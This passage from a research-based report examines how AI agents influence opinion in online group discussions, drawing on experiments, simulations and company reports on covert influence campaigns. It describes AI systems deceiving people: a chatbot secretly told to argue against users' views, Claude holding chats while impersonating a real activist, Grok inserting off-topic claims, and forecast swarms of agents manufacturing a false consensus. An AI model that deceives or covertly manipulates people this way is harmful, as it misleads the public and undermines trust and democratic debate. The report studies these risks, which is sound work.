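| None | 45.5 |
| Each person gives the agent 2% of the weight instead of 10% | 41.2 |
| A rival agent joins and stays at 0 | 41.5 |
| People ignore anyone more than 30 points away | 40 |
| The agent stops posting | Back to 40 |

People are likely to give little weight to a new account with no history, and even less after catching it in a falsehood, as did the quiz takers who learned to discount Claude's arguments after it had misled them. In the variant Wolitzky describes, people ignore views far from their own, which can divide a group into clusters that each reach their own consensus. These clusters are fragile. In Mäs and Flache's simulations, a 1% chance of being influenced by someone outside the usual range was enough to merge the clusters in the long run.

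Distrust could also push people away from the agent's position, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) found no evidence that participants moved away from the views of people they disliked or strongly disagreed with, and the opponents in Mäs and Flache's experiment moved closer together. But *Polarization on Social Media* cites some evidence that people distance themselves from opposing views online, and concludes that it is unclear whether contact with political opponents brings opinions together or drives them apart.

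The prediction in the last row of the table fits the persuasion experiments best. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, people drift back towards their starting opinions, as most participants did in the months after talking with an AI, whereas in DeGroot's they keep the opinions they held when the agent stopped. The experiments suggest that an *s* of 1 is unrealistic, and so is the resulting prediction that a single tireless agent persuades everyone. They don't prove that Friedkin and Johnsen's model is right, since people who forget the AI's arguments would also drift back.

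The network also changes as people join, leave or stop reading one another. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) extends Friedkin and Johnsen's model to such cases, but departures also make opinion change harder to measure. Suppose five of the nine people start at 20 and four at 65, for an average of 40. If two of the strongest supporters of the closure tire of arguing and leave, the average among the remaining seven is 45.7. An operator who measured only the people still in the thread would see almost exactly the shift that the model predicts for one successful agent, although nobody had changed their mind.

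New arguments can divide a group that agreed. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) uses a model to show that people with conflicting interests may reach consensus only because they lack information. For example, a parent and a shopkeeper might both support closing Mill Street until someone points out that delivery vans would have to stop two streets away. The shopkeeper might then turn against the closure while the parent still supports it.

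## Experiments with AI participants in group discussions

The opinion models represent a software agent as a group member whose opinion never changes. Researchers have also put language models into live group discussions to see how people respond. The groups were small and the sessions lasted less than two hours, so the experiments show more about how influence begins than about whether it lasts.

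### Agreeing on a description

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 players describe the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired the players at random, and each partner wrote one sentence without seeing the other's. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were, with higher scores earning them more money. Players knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AI agents were taking part, if any.

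The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity between the final sentences of every pair of players, with 1 as the maximum:

| AI agents | People | Agreement | Difference from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 | +4.3% |

With three agents, the group settled on a description in the people's style, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, it settled on one in the agents' style, using words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". With numbers of agents in between, neither side fully adopted the other's wording. In every group with eight or more agents, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs.

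The agents had this influence because they all ran on the same model and so described the shape in similar words before they had met anyone. They also changed their sentences less than people did. Over ten rounds, a person in the group with eight agents would meet three or four of them, all saying much the same thing, and six or seven people who at first each said something different. The agents' wording was therefore probably the most common one that person saw, even though most partners were human. Adopting it raised the person's expected score and made the wording more common still, so it could spread without the agents persuading anyone or coordinating with one another.

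Two further tests with eight agents support this explanation. When Chen and colleagues used a weaker model that could not keep its wording consistent, agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.73. When they told the original agents to stick to their own wording, agreement fell by a further 9.6%, but the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final description.

The percentages are uncertain because each row of the table describes a single group. Part of the dip also results from the share of pairs made up of a person and an agent, which was 52% in the group with 12 agents and 39% in the group with 18. If people and agents had kept describing the shape differently, average agreement would have been lowest near an even split and higher at 75% agents, even if no one had influenced anyone else. This can't explain why agreement was lowest with eight agents, or why people moved towards the agents'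 wording.

The researchers report that the eight agents contributed 60.7% of the final words. This measure adjusts for the number of agents and people, so 50% would mean that the average agent and the average person had equal influence. An agent therefore had about one and a half times the influence of a person.

In a questionnaire afterward, people were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents, although that group had only six people. Those six also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did. They had adopted the common wording without much liking it, so they appeared to support it more than they did.

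As in Centola and colleagues' naming game, players earned money by matching and had little reason to care which description won, so they agreed much more easily than they would in a dispute over values. Chen and colleagues suggest that their results help quantify when swarms of covert accounts could create an appearance of consensus, but a threshold from this game is weak evidence of how many accounts it would take to change views on a policy. The result may apply better to a debate's vocabulary. If one model writes many of the replies in a thread, people could pick up its terms and still disagree.

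### Three agents around one person

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tested disagreement more directly. Each of 127 people in the United Kingdom and United States discussed one factual claim and one value question, such as a policy preference, with three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. The participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 at the start and again during four rounds of discussion.

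The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Agents opposing the person | Result on factual claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Three throughout | Opinions changed most and fastest, and confidence rose early |
| Minority | One throughout, with two in support | Opinions changed least and most slowly |
| Growing minority | One at first, two in round 3, three in round 4 | Confidence rose late but stayed up |

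On factual claims, the majority changed opinions more than the growing minority did, by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations depending on the round. Midway through, people facing a majority were more confident than those facing a minority, by 0.67 to 0.80 standard deviations. By the end, people facing the growing minority were more confident than those facing the constant one, by 0.77 standard deviations. Lee and Lee suggest that watching agents change sides can feel like seeing evidence accumulate, even if nobody has added new evidence.

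On value questions, the arrangements made much less difference and opinions moved about 7 points less. This matters for most political threads. For example, a false majority may help convince people that crashes fell during a trial road closure, but do little to change how they weigh safety against longer journeys.

Even the factual result has two weaknesses. First, the comparison of opinion changes ignored their direction, so someone who moved 20 points away from the agents counted the same as someone who moved 20 points towards them. When the researchers took direction into account, the overall difference between the majority and the growing minority narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). Second, three opponents can supply more opposing arguments than one, and in the minority arrangement the other two agents argued for the person's own side. The experiment therefore can't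 separate the pressure of being outnumbered from the effect of hearing more arguments, the two explanations at issue in the old dispute between social comparison and persuasive arguments theory.

Some people became more certain of their original view. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, or failed to respond to what people had written, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and resisted it. When only one agent dissented, some participants dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously because it seemed independent. Participants also became suspicious when agents changed sides without explanation. These findings come from written reflections after the chat, so they show how people explained their reactions rather than what caused them. Still, they suggest that several online accounts repeating one argument could be less persuasive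 than a single account that responds to what people write.

### An earlier debate that people won

People were much more persuasive than AI agents in an earlier experiment, *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, first released in February 2024). The agents used GPT-4 and Llama 2. In 37 games with 97 active students, players spent up to an hour in one-to-one text chats about which of four diets best combined nutrition with care for the climate. Some games had only people, some had only agents, and some had three seats for people and three for agents. The researchers told the students about the agents only after the game.

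The odds that a person changed their opinion were 6.25 times as high after talking with another person as after talking with an agent. In the raw counts, people changed their opinion in 39 of 295 cases (13%) after talking with a person and in 4 of 134 (3%) after talking with an agent. The ratio is very uncertain because the second group had only four changes, and the data are consistent with values from about 2 to 25.

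The age of the models only partly explains why these results differ from those of later one-to-one experiments, in which AI persuaded people better than experts did. Flamino and colleagues designed their agents to behave like ordinary players, with assigned levels of stubbornness and confidence, whereas the later models were told to persuade people with information. The agents also readily changed their own opinion, doing so in 32% of their conversations with people. Players earned one point for each person they converted and three for finishing with the most popular opinion, so someone whose opponent had just conceded had even less reason to switch. People also rated the agents as less confident than human players, although the agents kept to the topic better.

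### Counterarguments in a group with unequal power

An AI's counterarguments can change how a discussion feels without changing the decision. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose a team leader and a contractor. Instructions led the seniors to prefer the safe candidate and the junior to prefer the bold one, and the junior believed the seniors would decide part of the junior's pay.

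Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the emerging majority view after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half, the junior could also send private messages to GPT-4o, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Everyone could see which posts came from the AI, but only the junior knew about the private channel.

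The juniors gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Psychological safety means feeling able to disagree without being punished for it. The automatic counterarguments barely changed it, but the juniors felt less marginalized and more satisfied. One junior was glad not to be the only person who stood out. The relayed messages had the opposite effect. Seniors often ignored the AI's posts, which was harder for a junior who knew the ignored opinion was their own.

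The decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a companion paper, concludes that neither form of AI support was enough to change the outcome. That is reasonable, but each form was tested in only 12 groups, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Some participants said they might have paid more attention to messages that appeared to come from a person. A covert account would keep seniors from discounting messages because they came from an AI, but it would also deceive them.

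Even in groups without a hierarchy, better discussion doesn't necessarily lead to a different decision. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose the best city for a sporting event. Each member lacked some of the relevant facts, so the groups had to pool what they knew. A GPT-4o facilitator got the groups to share more information, mainly by raising the engagement of the least active members. Neither this facilitator nor a human one significantly affected which city the groups chose.

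### Helping a group find agreement

Facilitators work in the open and have no side to promote. The best-known AI facilitator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas and described in *Science* in 2024. It writes statements that people with different views might all accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the procedure:

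1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's written opinion.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the winner, or several leading statements to vote on.
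5. Members criticize the winning statement, and the software repeats the process to produce a revised one.

Suppose nine people discuss Mill Street, and the software predicts these rankings of three statements:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Close it | Close it during school hours | Keep it open |
| 3 | Keep it open | Close it during school hours | Close it |
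| 2 | Close it during school hours | Keep it open | Close it |

The Schulze method, the researchers' example of a voting rule, compares the statements in pairs. Closing the street during school hours beats closing it altogether by 5 to 4 and beats keeping it open by 6 to 3, so it wins, although only two people ranked it first.

The original experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and used a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The AI's lead was modest, but it produced statements in seconds, while the mediators took minutes. The groups were also less divided afterward. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion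 to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight.

*Beyond Moderation* presents Stanford's Dynamic Deliberation, which uses AI to support a continuing discussion. Between rounds, people vote on AI-written consensus statements, and the AI then proposes points to focus on next. Participants preferred the resulting conversations, which were also more nuanced. The effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views.

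A facilitator is steering a group rather than helping it when someone other than the members chooses the outcome. If everyone on Mill Street held the opposite opinion, a fair facilitator would produce the opposite statement, but a campaign against the closure would keep arguing against it. Members must also be able to reject the facilitator's proposals.

A facilitator can still steer the group through the options it offers. If the software in the Mill Street example never drafts the compromise about school hours, keeping the street open beats closing it by 5 to 4. Someone who opposes the closure can therefore get their preferred result by leaving out the compromise, without changing the rankings or the vote. Participants might not notice the omission or object to it, because they never saw a draft of the compromise.

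An AI system can steer a discussion even when nobody intends it to. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided real money among charities. One LLM facilitator, which the researchers presented as neutral, reduced the share given to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, although the study's main measures suggested no effect. The researchers looked at several outcomes, so chance may have contributed to this result. Participants often said that facilitators made the discussion more inclusive, but their shares of the conversation did not become more equal, so a group's approval is weak evidence that a facilitator is fair.

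Looking for common ground may also push a group further in the direction it already leans. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two AI facilitators at Delft University of Technology in discussions of home insulation rules and offshore wind power. One summarized the discussion and looked for agreement. The other compared the discussion with profiles built from a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people, identified a missing viewpoint, and gave evidence-based arguments for it.

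Two of the four groups became more extreme on average with the facilitator that looked for agreement, most clearly a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. Most groups became more moderate with the facilitator that added missing views. This fits persuasive arguments theory, since a summary of a one-sided discussion repeats arguments people have already heard. But the study had only 16 students and no discussions without AI, and Xia and colleagues call their results descriptive. The results don't show that seeking agreement generally makes groups more extreme, and groups in the Habermas Machine experiments instead became less divided.

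Agreement may also not be the right goal for a group discussion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want discussion to be organized around reaching consensus. A group may learn more from a clear account of why its members disagree than from a statement vague enough for all of them to accept. In that respect, a facilitator that raises missing objections may serve a group better than one that writes compromises, even though its messages look more like those of a counterargument system.

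### Groups made only of models

Live groups are expensive, so researchers often simulate them by giving language models the roles of different people. An operator could rehearse a campaign the same way. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested how realistic such simulations are. They recorded 2,788 Americans discussing 107 topics in 697 groups of four. Each person privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale, wrote public posts, chatted with each of the other three members, and then privately rated their opinion again. The researchers then created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a model that person's demographic details, initial opinion and first post, and had the twins continue the discussion.

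The simulated groups agreed too readily. The table shows how much the spread of opinions within a group, measured by the standard deviation, changed during the discussion:

| | Public posts | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the human discussions | −0.11 | −0.06 |

In private, the twins converged more than three times as much as the people they represented. They overreacted slightly to their partners' opinions in each chat, and the effect added up. In one discussion, a person who thought the mainstream news was biased and untrustworthy still said so in the last round, but the person's twin said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

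Fine-tuning brought the spread closer to the human figure, but errors remained in how individual opinions changed. A simulation can match a group's average convergence but be wrong about whose minds change, which would mislead an operator deciding whom to answer. The simulations were also less accurate when the twins responded to one another's messages than when they responded to real human ones, and an operator rehearsing a new campaign would have no human replies to use.

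Other simulations have produced different behavior. Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, had two copies of a small Llama model debate 362 topics from r/changemyview. After three rounds, their final positions had an average similarity of 0.88, although nobody had told them to agree. That figure probably overstates their agreement, because two texts on the same topic can score as similar even when their positions are opposed. When Reza told two copies of another model to be contrarian, the results varied widely under a neutral moderator and shifted towards agreement under one assigned to build consensus.

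Newer models can keep their initial answers instead of yielding to other participants. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models that discussed 50 opinion questions in groups of two or three ended with their initial answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. The researchers point out that the models worked from the same question and the same knowledge, so they had little new information to exchange. Real forum users differ in what they have seen and what they stand to lose. A simulated campaign could therefore succeed with one model and fail with another for reasons unrelated to its arguments or to the people it is meant to persuade.

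## Effects and campaigns outside the laboratory

Operators in the real world can't ensure that people see their arguments the way researchers can in an experiment. A field experiment from November 2026 shows how much difference this makes.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot app and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. They paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, on any subject they liked. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

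| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point (could be chance) | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.069. Weekly surveys detected no effect at any point and no clear sign of one building up.

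One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to encounter it. When only a third had after five weeks, they added an economics story to every user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page.

They had also picked a favorable subject, since basic income can come up in conversations about work or money. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations on the app, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Political topics also appear to be rare in ordinary chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting.

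But low exposure explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People who never heard an argument therefore account for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between the two methods, and the weakness of the arguments the others heard accounts for a factor of about five. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

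Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. Among people who had a chance to discuss the subject in the 24 hours before it, the estimated effect of a persuasive conversation was 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers chose this group after the fact, so the figure is only suggestive.

A company could tell its chatbot to argue more forcefully, but users noticed even these brief remarks. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

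### How a forum differs from a private assistant

People who open a forum thread have already chosen its topic. Someone who opens a thread about closing Mill Street expects arguments about the closure, so an operator doesn't have to wait for an opening or work the subject into an unrelated conversation.

A smaller test by Velez and colleagues gives some idea of how much it matters whether the subject comes up. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot and secretly instructed some of the chatbots to present social media positively. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced discussion, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion was about five times as effective when the subject was guaranteed to come up, but still less than half as effective as the open conversation about basic income. The ratio is rough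 because the two tests used different topics.

In other ways the assistant has the advantage over a forum reply. It has the user's full attention, nobody else in the conversation contradicts it, and people came to trust this assistant a little more during the first month. People who seek out political discussion also tend to have firmer views. A covert reply is therefore more likely than a covert assistant to reach someone interested in the subject, but perhaps less likely to change that person's mind. It isn't clear which difference matters more, because the Zurich team, which had the best opportunity to find out, did not survey readers.

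A company caught slanting its assistant also has more to lose than the operator of a covert account, because it could lose customers rather than just an account.

### Documented campaigns

The best evidence about covert campaigns comes from AI companies, which catch some operators using their models and publish what they find. They often rate a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, with higher categories requiring wider exposure. Category 1 means the content stayed on one platform with little sign that real people picked it up. Category 2 means it appeared on several platforms but did not spread beyond the campaign's own accounts.

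OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian campaign that combined planted articles with what the company calls mass commenting. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments drew relatively few likes, views or replies. The operators also placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, and one outlet that published them had almost two million Facebook followers. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm, but OpenAI could not identify the firm.

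Earlier Iranian campaigns also drew little response on social media. OpenAI (2025) found that typical tweets from one network, whose accounts posed as Latinos, got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. In a campaign around the 2024 American presidential election, most of the posts OpenAI identified received little or no response.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers nine influence operations. The table lists those most relevant to online discussion, along with two of OpenAI's cases:

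| Actor, as identified by the company | Task done by AI | Scale | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian operators (OpenAI, 2025) | Tweets about talks with the United States | Not stated | 150–350 views per tweet, Category 1 |
| Iranian operators (OpenAI, January 2025) | Tweets | Main X account had 157 followers | At most a few responses per tweet, low Category 2 |
| One person in Kenya (Anthropic) | Tweets praising a minister and attacking the opposition | Batches of 50 | Category 1 |
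| French advertising agency (Anthropic) | News articles in about 20 languages | At least 8,913 articles, about 70 sites and over 250 commenting accounts | Little engagement, Category 2 |
| Turkish technology company (Anthropic) | Software for targeting Malaysian voters and running accounts, rewritten news | About 1,000 X accounts | Category 2 |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group (Anthropic) | Live chats in the name of a real activist, profiles of his contacts | False headline sent to more than 30 contacts | Category 2 |
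| One person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (Anthropic) | Briefings, testimony and profiles of politicians | About 300 social media accounts | Category 3 |

The Kenyan case is the clearest example of AI-written posts meant to pass as ordinary public opinion. The operator supplied the talking points and the model turned them into tweets, as it did for the operator's retail clients. In the French case, Claude wrote the articles, but Anthropic does not say what produced the comments that promoted them.

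Most of these campaigns broadcast a message instead of answering what people had said. The main exception is the campaign that impersonated an activist. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts and then hold political conversations with contacts who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realize they were talking with AI. This was closer to the one-to-one conversations in which AI does so well in experiments, and it exploited people's trust in someone they knew. Anthropic did not measure whether the conversations changed anyone's opinion.

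Other campaigns try to make existing voices look more popular. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that took part in American debates about AI. They used invented American and Chinese immigrant identities to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. This makes the influencer's views look more widely shared, even if the posts persuade no one.

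The campaigns with the widest reach relied on established media. Anthropic gave its highest rating, Category 4, to a Russian-run operation whose material aired daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic. According to NPR, the widest-reaching operation OpenAI has found was a Russian hoax that tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Polish news report about one event led a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on the nationalist's admirers. AI seems to have contributed little to the hoax's success, since its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors.

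In May 2024, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI helps the operators of influence campaigns write more and translate better but does not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). None of the campaigns OpenAI had disrupted by then relied on AI-generated content alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) likewise describes AI as one tool among several. Better writing still helped the Iranian campaign of October 2026. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier such operators would have had much more trouble writing articles that real outlets would publish.

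AI companies see only the campaigns that use their own models. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) instead examined all the comments that European public broadcasters received on Instagram and Facebook from April 2025 to March 2026. There were at least 17.5 million, and among them the study found political campaigns, automated hate speech and commercial spam. Iran attracted more coordinated activity than any other topic, though coordination alone does not show that AI wrote a comment.

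### The forecast of AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues argue in *Science* (2026) that much more capable campaigns are coming, run by swarms of AI agents. The agents in a swarm have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, vary what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Older bot networks tended to repeat themselves, and networks of paid human commenters were expensive. A swarm could avoid both problems, join many communities at once and stay in them for months.

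Some researchers see the main danger as synthetic consensus, the false impression that most people hold a view. They also warn of coordinated harassment and of fake discussions that end up in the training data of later AI models.

Their argument combines things that have already happened with things that may happen:

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| One operator can use AI to run many accounts | Observed, for example in the Malaysian campaign |
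| Agents keep memories and shared instructions | Observed in the operation that impersonated an activist, but with human managers approving content |
| Agents coordinate and improve their messages by themselves | Mostly a forecast, since people set the message in the campaigns described above |
| Readers take the accounts for independent people | Plausible, since no forum user told the Zurich team that they suspected its accounts |
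| The false majority changes private opinion | Some support from small experiments on factual claims, little on values |
| The changes add up to damage to democracy | Forecast |

The argument that AI systems make these campaigns cheaper is stronger than the argument that they change readers' minds. An operator with a thousand agents can produce more text than one with ten employees, but the number of agents is a poor guide to how much each reader's opinion will shift. If conformity in forums levels off after a few opponents, as it did in Asch's experiments, extra accounts would be more useful for reaching other threads than for adding replies to the same one.

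Today's failures are also limited evidence against the forecast, because a campaign that posts batches of tweets to an account with 157 followers does not test what an adaptive swarm could do inside an established community. Schroeder and colleagues may be right about the technology and wrong about how much people's opinions change, or the reverse.

### Does missing evidence mean missing influence?

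Some writers doubt that AI persuasion matters much outside experiments. Tadepalli, who argued that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, asks where all the AI persuasion is if the models are so good at it. Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is worthwhile but far smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text would suggest.

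Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought, estimates that current AI is somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion. This is lower than the experiments suggest because Linch defines persuasion broadly, including building relationships and capturing the attention of large audiences, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments.

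A weakness of that inference is that small effects in the world may mean either that AI persuades poorly under ordinary conditions or that few competent people have tried to use it. Linch also grants that experiments may not bring out the models' full ability, and regards the Zurich experiment as more realistic than most because its software used lies, as a real campaign probably would.

DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, though whether they change public opinion remains an open question. Quantity matters because a small effect on each reader can add up over a large audience, but only if the readers are real people and the posts influence them at all.

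Linvill and Patrick Warren, also of Clemson University, think researchers often look for the wrong effect. They describe in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), how they tracked 11 false stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that a Russian campaign had spread on X through influencers. Each story contained a word that hardly anyone had used in connection with Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier" in a story about his wife's supposed shopping trip, so Linvill and Warren could compare the share of posts about him that contained the word before and after the story appeared. In the week after its release, a story accounted for an average of about 8% of the X conversation about him.

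Such a campaign can succeed without changing anyone's beliefs, because it crowds out other subjects and may mislead politicians about what the public cares about. Mentions of Cartier started near zero, so it is hard to attribute their rise to anything but the jewelry story. But people who mocked or debunked the story also had to mention Cartier, so the 8% includes opponents of the campaign. The stories were also well documented, and researchers may be more likely to document the ones that spread. According to the interview, influencers spread the stories, not AI-written comments. The case therefore shows that a covert campaign can change what people discuss, but not that automated replies can.

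Whether the lack of visible effects counts against AI influence depends on how likely such effects would be to show up. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI campaigns have a certain kind of influence. With invented detection rates, and assuming that researchers never find influence where there is none, the estimate should change as follows when they find nothing:

| Kind of influence | Chance that researchers would have found it | Probability after they find nothing |
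|---|---|---|
| Large shifts in national opinion | 80% | 17% |
| Small shifts in scattered discussions | 5% | 49% |

Failing to find an effect is almost no evidence against a small one, because small shifts in opinion are hard to detect. Two polls would each need about 39,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in support between them, and researchers would still have to show that AI caused the change. Velez and colleagues estimated a one-point effect of covert persuasion on a vote, and even their experiment could not distinguish it from zero.

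The companies' engagement figures cannot fill this gap. A silent reader who is persuaded by a reply may not like it or share it, so a counterargument system could succeed and still receive the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale. An operation can also appear more effective than it is. The Malaysian platform included a request for a million artificial views of the prime minister's account, and Russian operators told their superiors about successes they had nothing to do with.

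The published cases also do not represent all campaigns. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, which should make the record look more impressive than the average. But it also stopped several campaigns before they could find an audience, and it cannot see what happens after a campaign goes live. Operators who run open models on their own computers never appear in its records, and more careful operators are presumably underrepresented.

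On balance, the record is good evidence that AI-written comments have not yet caused large, lasting swings in national opinion. It covers little about local forums, where changing a few dozen minds might decide whether a street closes. Nobody has shown that AI-written comments have had that effect, and experiments on paid participants can't replace measuring how the comments affect forum readers.

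### AI text and summoned chatbots in ordinary threads

The campaign reports also cannot tell us how much of a political forum is AI-written, because they count only what the companies caught. The usual alternative is to run an automatic detector over a sample of comments. Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share they flag differs from the true share:

flagged share = (true share × detection rate) + (human share × false alarm rate)

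Suppose AI wrote 2% of the comments in a forum, and a detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the human comments. It will flag about 3.6% of all comments (1.6% written by AI and 1.96% by humans), so more than half of the flagged comments will be human. If AI wrote 20%, the same detector would flag 17.6%. Estimates for forums with little AI text therefore depend heavily on the false alarm rate, which may be higher for the short, informal comments common in political arguments than for the texts used to test the detector.

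Even a perfect count of AI-written comments would not measure how many participants are fake. It would include a sincere opinion about Mill Street that someone had a chatbot tidy up, and it would leave out comments that a paid commenter typed by hand.

Chatbots also take part in discussions openly. On X, a user can tag Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in a reply and ask whether a claim is true, and Grok answers publicly in the thread. The answer can influence bystanders, especially if they regard Grok as a neutral referee, even though it does not pose as a citizen or make one side look larger than it is.

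When a user summons a chatbot into a thread, the user has already raised the subject and asked for a verdict, so the chatbot avoids the problem that limited the covert assistant. A better guide to its potential influence is therefore the test on social media, in which a slanted chatbot changed the opinions of people who had agreed to discuss the topic, rather than the eight weeks of passing remarks about basic income. But other users in the thread can challenge the answer or ask a different chatbot.

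The label shows who is speaking but not the chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the remarks were out of place. A slant that appeared only when users asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot and would have reached the people most interested in the answer.

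## Detection, disclosure, model safeguards and law

A covert debate system needs a language model, accounts to post from, and readers who believe its comments come from ordinary people. AI companies, platforms and lawmakers can all intervene, but each usually sees only part of the operation.

### Safeguards at the model

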